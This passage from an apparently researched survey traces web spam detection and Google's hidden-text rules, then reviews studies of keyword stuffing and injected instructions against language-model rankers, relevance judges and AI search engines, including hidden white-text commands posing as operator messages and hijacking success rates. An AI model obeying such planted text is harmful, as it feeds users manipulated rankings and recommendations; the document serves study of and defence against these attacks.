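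A single decision tree found 82.1% of the spam. Ten trees, each trained with extra weight on the pages that earlier ones had got wrong, found 86.2%, and 91.1% of the pages they flagged were spam. The ten trees misjudged 526 pages (3.1%), including 199 legitimate ones. Those 199 were 1.3% of the legitimate pages in the sample, but at the same rate an engine would have wrongly flagged some 650,000 English pages in the full crawl.

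Ntoulas and colleagues expected spammers to adapt, such as by adding common words to meaningless text, and aimed only to make spam cost more than it earned. Their method had a more basic weakness against hidden text, because it looked for pages whose words were abnormal overall and would have passed a normal article with one line of invisible keywords. It also checked only one copy of each page, so a spammer could defeat it by cloaking, which here meant sending the crawler a respectable article copied from elsewhere.

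### Comparing copies to find cloaking

Wu and Davison showed in *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web* that requesting a page once as a crawler and once as a browser, then comparing the copies, is too simple a test for cloaking, because the copies can differ for legitimate reasons. A college home page may feature a different professor on every visit. Some sites also leave out advertising links or visitor-tracking codes for crawlers, which search engines allow.

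To distinguish cloaking from ordinary page changes, Wu and Davison downloaded four copies of each page, alternating between identifying themselves as a browser and as Google's crawler. If the two browser copies differ from each other as much as they differ from the crawler copies, the page is probably just changing. If the browser copies match but the crawler copies contain extra text, such as a list of pop stars and digital cameras, the site is probably cloaking.

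Downloading every page on the web four times would take a lot of resources, so the researchers started with one crawler copy and one browser copy of each page. A page went on to the second stage only if the crawler's copy contained more than three words that were missing from the browser's copy. The program then fetched the other two copies and passed 162 features to a classifier trained on 1,285 pages the researchers had labelled by hand. On labelled pages held back for testing, 93% of the pages it flagged were deceptive, and it found 85% of the deceptive ones.

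Wu and Davison also ran the system on 4.4 million pages listed in the Open Directory, a web catalogue. The first stage discarded almost 92% of them. The second flagged 46,806, and after allowing for errors, they estimated that about 52,000 pages, more than 1% of the directory, cloaked deceptively. A check of 400 candidates supported using four copies, because with only two, the share of flagged pages that were deceptive fell from 91.5% to 77%.

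The estimate is a minimum, because the researchers worked from a university's internet addresses and could not see cloaking aimed at the addresses of Google's crawlers. The method would probably have missed BMW as well. The doorway pages seem to have sent the same file to everyone and relied on the browser to run the script, so two downloads made without running it would have matched. Spirin and Han call script redirection the most widespread kind and, for this reason, the hardest for crawlers to detect. Google's crawler now runs scripts, so putting a redirect in a script is no longer enough to hide it.

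### Google's present rules and penalties

Google's current published rules, which also cover its AI-written answers, treat keyword stuffing and hidden text as separate offences. Its examples of stuffing, all of which can be visible to readers, are lists of phone numbers that add nothing of substance, blocks of text naming every city a page is meant to rank for, and phrases repeated until they sound unnatural.

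Google's rule on hidden text covers text hidden by colour, size, position or zero opacity. It also forbids hiding a link in a single small character, such as a hyphen in the middle of a paragraph. The off-screen links on WordPress.org would break this rule today, and the articles might break a separate rule against hosting outsiders' content mainly to exploit a site's existing ranking.

Google exempts collapsed menus, text for screen readers and similar content from its ban on hidden text. It also doesn't treat a newspaper's paywall as cloaking if Google can see everything a subscriber sees.

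Google finds violations with automated systems and, where needed, human reviewers, who can impose what it calls a manual action. The offending site may then rank lower or disappear from the results. Hackers sometimes plant hidden words and links in other people's sites, so the owner is not always responsible.

Established organisations have continued to break the rules. Google temporarily removed the Dutch newspaper Trouw after finding dozens of hidden words on hundreds or thousands of its pages. The paper complained that it had received no warning, as BMW had, but Cutts replied in *Communication in other languages* that Google had emailed it. According to ABC News' *Google Bans and Buries Web Sites*, Google also blocked the website of Kay Bailey Hutchison's campaign for governor of Texas over hidden text in its code.

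### Whether stuffing still works

Google's rules describe the penalties but give no figures for how much stuffing escapes them or how much it gains when it does. The evidence from BMW and WordPress.org is indirect and about twenty years old. WordPress.org's pages ranked 26th and 29th for "pet insurance", which would have brought few visitors. Search Engine Watch found no high rankings for mesothelioma searches, though Google had begun removing the pages by then. The site had so many articles on so many subjects that it may still have drawn some traffic from rarer searches.

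A post copied to a Spanish BMW owners' forum, BMWFAQ's *BMW fuera de Google*, says that a bmw.de page ranked first for "gebrauchtwagen bmw" before the ban. This is weak evidence that the doorway pages worked, because BMW's own site should come first in a search for used BMWs anyway. A better clue comes from the marketing agency Webcertain, which reported that the site's rankings for the German words for "used car" and "new car", without the brand name, were entirely different after it returned to Google. This suggests that the doorway pages had made a difference, but Webcertain did not say how much the rankings changed, and Google may have changed the site's standing in other ways.

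Neither case included a test with and without the extra words, like the one Sullivan ran on InfoPages in 1996. The BM25 formula suggests that a few added words could help a page in a search where few other pages match. In a popular search, the same words would have to outweigh links and hundreds of other factors, and the owner would risk losing the whole site's place in the results.

Sullivan told InternetNews, in *Google's Search Engine Smack Down*, that search engines avoid describing forbidden techniques in detail because the more precise the rules are, the closer people will come to breaking them. A spammer who learned exactly what Google had spotted could make a few changes and try again.

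## Keyword stuffing and injected instructions tested on language-model rankers

Researchers can test a ranker built from a language model by adding text to a passage, running the model again and checking how the grade or rank changes. They can do this because many of the models are free to download and public test collections supply queries, passages and human grades. Nobody outside Google could run a similar test on its results for "Neuwagen" without BMW's extra words. Most of the experiments on language models use collections from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, whose judges graded passages from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant).

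The researchers did not need to hide the added words, because a ranker works on extracted text. The passages are short, averaging about 56 words in the collection most of these studies use, so one added sentence makes up a much larger share of a passage than of a normal web page.

### How the models score a passage

An embedding retriever converts a text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. It calculates the vectors of all the passages in advance, calculates the query's vector when someone searches, and returns the passages whose vectors are closest to it. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

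score(q, d) = v(q) · v(d) / ( |v(q)| × |v(d)| )

Here v(q) is the query's vector and v(d) is the passage's. Training gives questions and their answers similar vectors even if they share no words, so a search for "car repair" can find a page about fixing automobiles. But each passage usually has a single vector that combines everything in it, so a copy of the query inside an unrelated passage moves the passage's vector closer to the query's.

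A neural reranker processes the query and the passage together. This is more accurate but too slow for millions of passages, so the reranker only reorders the top hundred or thousand results from a faster method such as BM25. The well-known reranker monoT5 puts the query and the passage into a short prompt that ends with the label "Relevant:". It then ranks passages by the probability that the next word is "true".

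A relevance judge is a general-purpose language model whose prompt contains a grading scale and instructions to assign a grade. Researchers use judges as a cheap substitute for human graders. Other prompted rankers receive several passages at once and choose among them.

In ordinary text, a passage that shares words with a query is more likely to answer it. These models have probably learned to rely on this, although none of them counts words as BM25 does.

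### Words from the ranker's own prompt

The first of these experiments added words from the ranker's prompt to the text, instead of words from the query. *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an advertisement for flea remedies and a question about how long fleas live. The ranker monoT5 gave the advertisement a 0.11 probability of being relevant. Repeating "true" at the start of the text raised this to 0.46.

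They then took the top 1,000 BM25 results for each query in the 2019 and 2020 TREC collections and added a word to each passage one to five times, at the start, at the end or at a random position. On the base version of monoT5, adding "relevant:" five times at the start moved a passage up an average of 64 places in the 2019 collection and 51 in the 2020 collection. The word doesn't depend on the query, so the author of such a page would not have to guess what people will search for.

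MonoT5 did not seem to treat the added words as a judgment of relevance, however. Adding "relevant: false" raised passages by an average of 47 places, compared with 31 for "relevant: true". Adding "information:", which does not occur in the prompt, raised them by 57 places on the base version and 112 on the smallest. The largest version slightly demoted passages stuffed with "relevant:" but raised those stuffed with "important" by 42 places. These averages come from the best position and number of copies for each word, so a spammer who had to guess them would do worse.

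The same words lowered each passage by about 22 places under BM25, because they matched nothing in the queries and made the passages longer. Under Electra, a reranker that takes no written prompt, adding "relevant:" raised passages by only 7 places, but adding "pertinent" raised them by 30. This suggests that some rerankers have learned to associate such words with relevance, whether or not the words are in a prompt.

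### Relevance judges and the copied query

In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2024) compared keyword stuffing and injected instructions on nine language models used as relevance judges, from Anthropic, Cohere, Meta and OpenAI. The paper's subtitle, "best café near me; this paper is perfectly relevant", contains an example of each.

The first tests used unaltered passages. The best judge, GPT-4o, agreed with TREC's human graders about as well as trained people agree with one another, but most of the models labelled too many passages relevant. The human graders labelled 33% of the passages relevant, while Cohere's Command-R+ labelled 70 to 84% relevant, depending on the prompt. The passages GPT-4o wrongly labelled relevant contained 81% of the query's words on average, compared with 74% for those it rightly labelled relevant and 71%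 for those it rightly rejected.

To test whether the query words themselves caused the errors, Alaofi and colleagues made 100-word passages of random, ungrammatical text, one for each of 53 queries, and inserted the query once. GPT-4 with the simplest prompt gave the top grade to about 14 of them (26%). It made this mistake less often when the query's words were scattered through the text. GPT-4o was much less susceptible.

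They also inserted queries into real passages that both the human graders and the model had rejected. These passages misled all the models more than the random text did, probably because a search system had originally retrieved them for the same queries and many were close to the topic. GPT-4's mistakes here were mostly grades of 1, which means the passage seems related but doesn't answer the query.

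To test injected instructions, the researchers began each passage with a sentence saying that it was devoted to the query and contained the exact answer. All the large models except Command-R+ gave the random passages a 0 every time. They made some errors on the real passages, but fewer than with a copied query, so on this evidence the 1990s tactic of keyword stuffing worked better than injected instructions.

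The added sentence, however, restated the definition of the top grade without telling the model to do anything. Under Zhang and colleagues' distinction for résumés, that makes it a data injection rather than an instruction. A false claim is easy to check when the passage is only a few lines long.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, found that four smaller open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters also overrated passages. On the full scale from 0 to 3, the models gave 45 to 67% of passages a higher grade than the human graders had. The models' confidence did not help identify their mistakes. In the 2019 collection, for example, Google's Gemma assigned its grade an average probability of 0.989 when it wrongly accepted a passage and 0.987 when it rightly accepted one.

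Yu and colleagues also rewrote passages without changing their meaning. Shorter versions got lower grades, and longer versions of poor passages got higher ones. A hidden paragraph might therefore raise a judge's grade for a weak page partly by making the page longer, whereas BM25 penalizes longer pages. In another test, they added one of three sentences to irrelevant passages: an answer that used none of the query's words, a sentence that used the words without answering, or the query itself. They concluded that judges can be highly sensitive to surface wording.

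### What repetition does to retrievers and rerankers

Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, tested query stuffing on all three kinds of model: five embedding retrievers, four rerankers and two judges. They placed one to three copies of the query at the start of randomly chosen passages. The attack counted as a success if a retriever ranked the stuffed passage in the top five of a collection of millions, a reranker ranked it in the top five of about a hundred, or a judge gave it a score of 2 or 3.

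| Model | Type | One copy | Two copies | Three copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-base | Retriever | 1.6% | 28.5% | 42.9% |
| E5 (supervised) | Retriever | 0.0% | 31.3% | 46.8% |
| monoT5-base | Reranker | 26.6% | 51.8% | 61.2% |
| RankT5-base | Reranker | 8.5% | 34.6% | 42.5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Judge | 1.4% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o | Judge | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Repetition, which spam filters had learned to catch in the 1990s, worked well on the retrievers and rerankers. It usually worked better when the rest of the passage was random words. With three copies of the query, 75% of these passages reached BGE-base's top five. Tamber and Lin suggest that the copied query has more influence when the passage has no topic of its own. Larger models were not reliably better at resisting the attack.

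Tamber and Lin's near-zero results for judges conflict less with Alaofi and colleagues' findings than they seem to. Both studies found that GPT-4o resisted queries copied into random text. Tamber and Lin's later study did not include GPT-4, which made the most striking errors in the earlier one. Tamber and Lin also drew their passages at random from the whole collection instead of using near misses for the same query, and they didn't count a grade of 1 as a success.

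Tamber and Lin then reversed the test, adding an unrelated sentence to passages that did answer the query. GPT-4o still gave 53% of these passages the top grade when the sentence came first, and 98% got at least a 2. Tamber and Lin call this a severe weakness. The second figure is less alarming, because under their grading scale a passage deserves a 2 if its answer is "hidden amongst extraneous information". The top grades are harder to defend, since they are meant for passages dedicated to the query. Someone who hides a message in a good page may therefore lower its grade only slightly or not at all.

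### Instructions to rankers that compare passages

Rankers that choose between passages behaved very differently when researchers gave them explicit commands. A pairwise ranker picks the better of two passages, a setwise ranker picks the best of a small set, and a listwise ranker orders a set. Qian, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested all three in *The Ranking Blind Spot*, with up to 4,096 trials for each combination of model and method.

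Researchers added an instruction and a marker to a passage that the model had not chosen. In what they called objective hijacking, the instruction told the model to abandon the ranking task and report which passage contained the marker. In criteria hijacking, the model was still asked to rank the passages, but the instruction redefined relevance so that the marked passage would be chosen.

Criteria hijacking put the marked passage first in at least 99.8% of trials in every format with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. With Qwen3-8B, a smaller model from Alibaba, it succeeded in 27% of pairwise trials, 62% of setwise trials and 29% of listwise trials. Qian and colleagues concluded that more capable models are easier to hijack, which they called counterintuitive. They attributed the weakness to models failing to clearly separate a passage's content from instructions planted in it, and dropping the original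 ranking criteria when instructions conflict.

In February 2026, Yin, Wang and colleagues repeated the trials in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* and got broadly similar results. They found that an error in the original listwise prompt for objective hijacking had produced invalid answers, and they corrected it with the original researchers' help. They also added more models, which made the relationship between model size and attack success less regular. In Google's Gemma 3 family, success rose fairly steadily with size. But pairwise objective hijacking succeeded 99.9% of the time against the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, more often than against any of the larger Qwen3 models.

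Yin and colleagues measured the harm to a whole page of results with nDCG@10, which scores the order of the top ten from 0 to 1 and gives the most weight to the first places. On the 2019 collection, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 0.72 without injected text and 0.09 with objective hijacking at the end of passages. BM25 alone scored 0.51, so a search engine under this attack would have done better without the language model.

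That test assumed an implausibly powerful attacker. The researchers put the instruction into every passage in the top 100 that human graders had marked irrelevant, and left the relevant ones alone. A real site owner controls a few pages and doesn't know the grades. The researchers call these conditions unlikely. The fall in nDCG also measures how much worse the results would be for searchers rather than how much one page could gain.

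Google's Flan-T5 models hardly responded to the injected instructions. In pairwise and setwise trials, Flan-T5-Large followed them 3.2% of the time on average, against about 70% for the similarly sized Qwen3-0.6B. The two Flan-T5 models also lost almost no ranking quality under attack, and the larger one scored 0.69 without an attack, close to the best models. Neither could produce valid listwise rankings, even without an attack, so their zeros in that format don't measure resistance to attack.

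Flan-T5 has an encoder that processes the whole input in both directions before a decoder writes the answer, whereas most current language models process text from left to right. Yin and colleagues suggest that the encoder makes the model less likely to favour an instruction near the end of the prompt, though they didn't test this explanation separately. Stuffing with copied queries still worked on MonoT5 and RankT5, which also have encoders and decoders, so the design does not protect against it.

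### Why the studies disagree about instructions

Large models nearly always ignored the added sentence in the study by Alaofi and colleagues, where they graded passages one at a time, but nearly always followed the one in the study by Qian and colleagues, where they compared passages to rank them. This difference in method may not fully explain the results, because a later experiment shows that commands can also work on models that grade passages singly.

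Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, tested both tactics on two judges in July 2026. Their instructions followed examples from a competition in manipulating AI judges. They measured how often a model overrated a passage compared with human graders, which happened fairly often even without any added text. (The table uses the baselines listed with the results. The paper's text gives lower ones, 19% and 23%.)

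| Added text | Overrated by GPT-OSS-20B | Overrated by Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 26% |
| Query phrase in English | 27% | 38% |
| Instruction in English | 69% | 54% |
| Query phrase in seven other languages | 25–31% | 30–36% |
| Instruction in seven other languages | 18–38% | 31–62% |

An English instruction was far more effective than a copied query on both models, the reverse of what Alaofi and colleagues had found. Both studies graded passages one at a time, so the wording of the added text most likely explains the difference. When the added text claims that the passage is relevant, the model still weighs that claim against the passage itself, but a command can lead it to skip this step. The models may also matter, since the two studies had none in common.

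Rankers may still be easier to hijack when they compare passages. Criteria hijacking made Qwen3-32B reverse its pairwise choice 95% of the time, while instructions in English raised its rate of overrating from 26% to 54% when it acted as a judge. The two percentages measure different things, but a ranker choosing between two passages can't reject both, and looking for a marker is a simple way to decide.

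An injected instruction may also have to fit the ranker's prompt. Objective hijacking told the model what form its answer should take, so the attacker had to know the format. In the original study, it worked on GPT-4.1-mini in 98% of pairwise trials but only 59% of listwise ones. Criteria hijacking did not depend on the format and worked almost every time in both kinds of trial. An attacker who copies a query doesn't need to know the format but does need to guess well what people will search for.

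The evidence on model size is mixed. Larger models were generally easier to hijack in the benchmark trials. With Qwen3-1.7B, criteria hijacking succeeded in only 3% of pairwise trials, perhaps because the model couldn't apply a new definition of relevance, but the simpler objective hijacking succeeded almost every time. Qian and colleagues also ran a small test with real web pages, in which the larger model was harder to manipulate. They took the top ten Google results for each of ten queries and added an instruction to the page that the model ranked last. Across 11 ranking prompts, the page moved by an average of 2.1 to 4.7 places with Llama-3-8B, but only 0.8 to 2.3 with Llama-3-70B.

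The instruction may have had only a modest effect in that test because the pages were longer. Yin and colleagues found that hijacking worked best in the collection with the shortest documents, about 50 words on average, and less well in one with an average of 292. They suggest that a longer text dilutes the instruction. Dilution does not explain why the instruction had less effect on the larger Llama, and ten queries are too few to establish whether page length was the cause.

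Position also matters: in setwise ranking, an instruction at the end of a passage did more damage than one at the start for 14 of the 15 models that Yin and colleagues tested. In pairwise ranking, moving the text from the end to the start cut criteria hijacking of Qwen3-32B from 95% to 58%. Alaofi and colleagues put their claim at the start, which may have weakened it. Stuffed queries, however, usually worked best on retrievers and rerankers when placed at the start.

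Even the studies from 2026 tested models released in 2025 or earlier. The attacks' success rates may not hold for newer models, especially for injected instructions, because developers train models to ignore instructions in outside text.

### Whether the added text reaches the model

All of these tests of instructions gave the altered passage directly to the model, but in practice a retriever has to find it first. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) tested how much difference this makes by building a complete shopping assistant. A retriever, either BM25 or an embedding model, picked ten products from an Amazon search collection. Qwen3-8B then reordered them and, in a second prompt, recommended three of the top five.

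The researchers altered the product that the reranker ranked tenth, which normally would not reach the final prompt. The table compares the usual test, which skips retrieval, with the full system. The figures are averages across the two retrievers.

| Text added to the tenth product | Still retrieved | Recommended, retrieval skipped | Recommended, full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction (criteria hijacking) | 59% | 44% | 15% |
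| Reasoning written by a language model | 95% | 50% | 54% |
| Review written by a language model | 92% | 55% | 47% |
| Prompt refined by repeated trials (TAP) | 88% | 57% | 40% |
| Strings computed from the model's weights | 75% | 2% | 1% |

The fixed instruction was the strongest method at the reranking stage, where it lifted the product from tenth place to about fourth on average. But it often prevented the product from being retrieved at all, because BM25 gives a matching word less weight in a longer description. With the usual settings, each query word has a term factor of 1.0 if it appears once in a description of average length. If an instruction doubles the description's length without repeating any of those words, the factor falls to 0.71. Adding one copy of the query as well would raise it to about 1.07.

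The template for the model-written reasoning similarly led the language model to mention the query several times. This method was the only one that did better in the full system than when retrieval was skipped. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the retriever, which ranked the text higher because it overlapped with the query. The most successful text therefore combined keyword stuffing, which got the product retrieved, with a persuasive case for recommending it. The experiment covered one type of search and one language model, and a real shop would also weigh ratings and sales, which a seller cannot change by editing a description.

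The texts that survived retrieval were also harder for standard detectors to recognise. Prompt Guard, a small model from Meta that looks for injected commands, caught nearly all the fixed instructions but almost none of the reasoning or reviews. After the researchers trained it on examples from 104 queries, it caught most texts of each kind. In a realistic mix of one altered product for every nine clean ones, about 29% of its alarms were false.

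Tamber and Lin trained a detector that missed at most 2.2% of the passages with copied queries or keywords. It also flagged 1.2% of the clean passages in the main collection, which would be more than 100,000 of the collection's 8.8 million passages.

Vo and colleagues instead asked a language model to delete injected text before grading. GPT-OSS-20B then overrated 25% of passages with English instructions, down from 69% and close to its normal rate. The standard version of the filter usually left copied queries in place because it did not recognise them as an attack. When the researchers told it to look for them, it removed nearly all the exact copies but missed some reworded versions.

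## Hidden text tested on AI search engines

In early 2023 the computer scientist Mark Riedl added white text to the white background of his academic profile page, asking Bing's chatbot to mention that he was an expert on time travel. Bing began to describe him that way when people asked about him. The software developer Simon Willison wrote about the trick that April in a post excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The game theory of prompt injections* (2023). In Schneier on Security's *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers* (2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier calls Riedl's trick probably the first example of its kind.

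Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, hid a similar note asking Bing to use the word "cow". GPT-4, the chatbot's underlying model, later wrote in a biography of him that he had won several awards, but none for his work with cows. In MIT Technology Review's *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster* (2023), Microsoft's head of AI security said there was "no silver bullet" against such attacks.

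The word "cow" is good evidence that the model read the hidden note, because it is very unlikely to have written such an odd word otherwise. Praise is harder to trace to hidden text. In 2024 Kevin Roose of the New York Times, whom chatbots had been treating as a threat, added white text and coded instructions to his website asking AI models to portray him favourably. Within days, chatbots were praising him, but he couldn't rule out coincidence. According to The Decoder's *New York Times writer exposes how AI models can be fooled*, he also hid a claim that he had won the Nobel Peace Prize for building orphanages on the moon, to check whether the models were reading the text.

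Willison had predicted that companies would soon use hidden text to tell AI search engines that their products were better than the competition. In December 2024 the Guardian tested whether that would work.

### The Guardian's test of ChatGPT search

OpenAI had recently given ChatGPT the ability to search the web. The Guardian built a fake website that looked like a page of product reviews, asked ChatGPT to read it, and then asked about a camera reviewed there. It tried three versions of the page:

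- With no hidden text, ChatGPT gave a favourable but balanced assessment based on the reviews.
- With a hidden instruction to review the camera favourably, the answer was always entirely positive, even when the visible page contained negative reviews.
- With hidden, glowing fake reviews and no instruction, the answer was also positive.

The second page contained an instruction injection, and the third contained a data injection. The third page's result is more worrying because training ChatGPT to ignore commands on web pages would not prevent it.

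The test was small, however. Neither Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Search Manipulated With Hidden Instructions* nor heise online's *Hidden hints on websites can poison ChatGPT Search* gives the number of trials, so "always" may describe only a few answers. Both make clear that the Guardian directed ChatGPT to the page, so the test shows what hidden text can do after ChatGPT opens a page, but not how often someone shopping for a camera would get an answer based on such a page.

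Search Engine Journal argued that this might be rare because ChatGPT's search drew on Bing's index, which presumably excludes sites with hidden text. It added that a site could get around that exclusion by cloaking its pages for OpenAI's own crawler.

OpenAI did not directly answer TechCrunch's questions about the test. According to The Star's *ChatGPT search is vulnerable, can easily mislead users* (2025), the company said only that it used a "variety of methods" against malicious sites and kept working to improve. Jacob Larsen, a security researcher consulted by the Guardian, saw a high risk that people would build websites purely to manipulate chatbots, though he thought OpenAI could fix part of the problem. Karsten Nohl of the security firm SR Labs compared the attack to tricks that Google and Microsoft had spent years learning to penalise, and expected that OpenAI would have to learn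 to do the same.

### From a web page to an answer

Hidden text has to get through four stages before it can affect an answer in ordinary use.

Retrieval comes first. *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023) described a typical design, close to that of Bing's chatbot at the time. A language model breaks the user's question into simpler queries and sends them to a conventional search engine, which returns a ranked list of pages. At this point hidden text is subject to the same checks as any other page content, including links, reputation and spam filters.

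The second stage is extraction. In the text extracted from Narayanan's biography page at Princeton University, the hidden note appears as an ordinary last line, directly below a sentence about a presidential award. The note now greets "chatbots" in general instead of Bing. But some services give the model only the short excerpts shown in search results, as Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) pointed out in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, so a note at the bottom of a page may never reach the model.

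In the third stage, selection, the service passes on only a few pages, sometimes after a second model has reordered or summarised them. If the summary leaves out a hidden sentence, that sentence does not reach the final stage, writing. There, the model combines the remaining text into an answer and chooses which sources to cite. Hidden text competes with the visible text on its own page and with the other selected pages.

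Even moderate losses at each stage add up. If hidden text had an independent 50% chance of getting through each of the four stages, it would affect about one answer in 16. Yin and colleagues measured such a loss when they added retrieval to the test of their shopping assistant. Most tests on AI search cover only one or two stages, so their success rates are usually higher than an attacker could expect in practice.

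### Hidden HTML and web summaries

Verma and Yadav (2025), in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, tested the effect of hiding text in different parts of a page's code. They made 282 web pages, half of them clean and half with an instruction hidden in one of eight places, chosen at random for each page. They then asked two models, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Google's Gemma 9B, to summarise each page in one paragraph.

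| Where the instruction was | Llama 4 Scout followed it | Gemma 9B followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Description meta tag | 17 | 6 |
| Comment in the code | 12 | 7 |
| Fully transparent text | 10 | 9 |
| Hidden script element | 2 | 0 |
| The other four places | 0 | 0 |
| Total, out of 140 pages | 41 (29%) | 22 (16%) |

The other four places were an element set not to display, an image description, a label for screen readers, and an attribute containing the instruction in encoded form. Because the hiding places were chosen at random, some were used on more pages than others, so the counts are not success rates for each place.

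Verma and Yadav read the summaries themselves and counted a success when the hidden instruction had its intended effect. In their main example, a page of customer reviews contained a hidden instruction to write like a pirate. The summary was neutral without the instruction but opened with "Avast ye, matey!" when it was included. That change is harmless and obvious to the user. A summary that left out a bad review would be harder to spot, and the test doesn't show how often an instruction to do that would work.

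The researchers also calculated how similar the summaries of the clean and altered versions were. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap in wording was 0.30 for Llama and 0.33 for Gemma, and the average similarity in meaning was about 0.70 for both. These averages are weak evidence about the attack, and the count made by hand is a better measure. Models often word a summary differently on a second attempt, and the study did not compare two summaries of the same clean page. The averages are also nearly equal for the two models, although Llama followed almost twice as many instructions.

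Each model received the full HTML source as well as the visible text. Meta tags, comments and script elements appear only in the source, so a service that gave its model only the rendered text would have avoided 31 of Llama's 41 failures and 13 of Gemma's 22. It would probably still have given the model the transparent text, just as it would include white text on a white background.

### Keyword stuffing in written answers

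A website owner might hide keywords instead of instructions. Aggarwal and colleagues tested keyword stuffing, with the added words visible, as one of nine ways to make a page more prominent in AI answers, a practice they named generative engine optimization.

For each of 1,000 test queries, the researchers took the top five Google results and had a language model rewrite one randomly chosen page. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 then answered the query from the five pages, citing its sources. The main score was the page's percentage share of the answer, measured by the number of words in the sentences that cited it. Sentences near the top counted for more because the researchers assumed people were more likely to read them. With five sources, an average page would score 20.

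GPT-3.5 also graded how prominent each source seemed, based on factors such as its relevance, its influence on the answer and how likely a user was to click on it. The researchers repeated part of the experiment on Perplexity, a commercial AI search engine.

| Change to the page | Share of answer, GPT-3.5 | Graded prominence, GPT-3.5 | Share of answer, Perplexity | Graded prominence, Perplexity |
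|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 19.3 | 24.1 | 24.7 |
| More of the query's keywords | 17.7 | 20.2 | 21.9 | 28.1 |
| Added statistics | 25.2 | 23.7 | 26.2 | 33.9 |
| Added quotations | 27.2 | 24.7 | 29.1 | 32.1 |

Keyword stuffing reduced a page's share of the answer by 8% with GPT-3.5 and 9% on Perplexity, but the graded prominence rose, by 14% on Perplexity. Quotations and statistics did better on every measure, probably because they gave the model material it could use in an answer. Search Engine Journal reported that adding keywords had "helped a lot" in this study, which is wrong for the share of the answer and at most partly right overall.

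The added statistics did not need a source. In one example, the rewriting model inserted an unsourced claim that robotic involvement had risen by 70% in a decade, and the page's visibility improved by 65.5%. A page owner could have hidden the same sentence in white text.

The experiment did not test whether keyword stuffing helps a page get retrieved, which is the main traditional reason for doing it, because Google had already retrieved the page. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) notes that most later research in this field also keeps the set of retrieved pages fixed. Extra keywords might help a page reach the top five and then slightly reduce its share of the answer, but a study with this design would detect only the reduction.

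### Hidden instructions and product recommendations

In 2024, Nestaas and colleagues at ETH Zürich tested hidden instructions on commercial services. They published 50 pages for invented products on their own domain and asked Bing Copilot, the successor to Bing's chatbot, to recommend a camera. One page contained an instruction in white text at font size 1. It imitated a message from the system's operator and told the model to recommend only the camera on that page and not to mention the message.

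Without hidden text, Bing always recommended both of two similar invented cameras. When one camera's page contained the hidden instruction, Bing recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the other. Bing had already been recommending that camera every time, so the whole advantage came from recommending the other one less often.

In a harder test, the invented camera competed with real cameras from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. The hidden instruction raised its recommendation rate from 34.0% to 59.4%, slightly above the 57.9% for the real ones.

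An instruction worked best on the search engines, but greeting Bing and praising the product was sometimes enough. When the praise repeated the words of the user's request, Bing mentioned only the attacker's camera in 36% of answers, compared with 0 to 9% otherwise. Matching the words of a query thus helped when Bing wrote its answer as well as in retrieval, where keyword stuffers have always relied on it. Nestaas and colleagues concluded that a defence aimed only at instructions might not be enough. They also doubted that anyone could draw a clear line between such manipulation and ordinary optimisation, which has long encouraged site owners to use the words that people search for.

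They then let several sellers use the trick at once. With four competing products, each seller gained by adding a hidden instruction, whatever the others did. But as more sellers did so, all four products were recommended less often than if none had. Claude 3 Opus, which the researchers reached through Perplexity, often declined to recommend anything when the pages contained competing instructions, whereas a conventional search engine would still have ranked one of the pages first.

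The hidden text could also be on somebody else's page. In a test with invented news sites, an instruction on one page told Bing to cite only a newspaper on another. This worked at most 25% of the time, compared with 95 to 100% for instructions on the product's own page, and it worked most often when the page with the instruction came last in the results. In 80% of the successful cases, Bing's answer did not mention the page with the instruction, so a user would have had little chance of finding out why Bing cited only the newspaper.

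All these requests directed the search engine to the researchers' domain, because their pages ranked too low to appear otherwise. Real customers wouldn't include such an instruction. To test whether the attack worked without it, Nestaas and colleagues added a footnote to their laboratory's page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, saying that the page was the only reliable source about the laboratory. When asked a general question about the laboratory, GPT-4o and Perplexity repeated the claim, and Bing and Perplexity often failed to cite the laboratory's main website, although it was the top search result. However, the GitHub page already ranked near the top for the laboratory's name, and a new shop would first have to reach a similar rank for a search such as "best camera".

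The researchers reported their findings to the affected companies in March 2024. Microsoft acknowledged the problem and said it was building further protections, so the rates for Bing come from a product that has since changed.

### Retrieval in Google's SearchInject study

*SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026), a November study by five researchers at Google and one at Harvard, covers the missing first stage. It tests how often a page carrying an instruction gets into the group of pages that the model reads, and whether a filter can keep it out. The researchers used a collection of 5,183 scientific abstracts instead of the live web, with 300 test queries and three retrieval methods, including BM25.

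For each query they built four pages, each using a different method to raise its rank. The first repeated the query's main words in its title and first sentence. The second, a "doorway" page, opened with a summary written for the query but, unlike BMW's doorway pages, did not redirect anyone. The third, a near duplicate, copied most of a relevant abstract. The fourth had the query's words in hidden metadata and fairly natural visible text. The table shows how often each page reached the top ten under BM25.

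| Method | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Words repeated in the title | 100% | 8.3% |
| Doorway summary | 100% | 23.0% |
| Near duplicate | 76.3% | 19.7% |
| Words in hidden metadata | 100% | 12.3% |
| All four | 94.1% | 15.8% |

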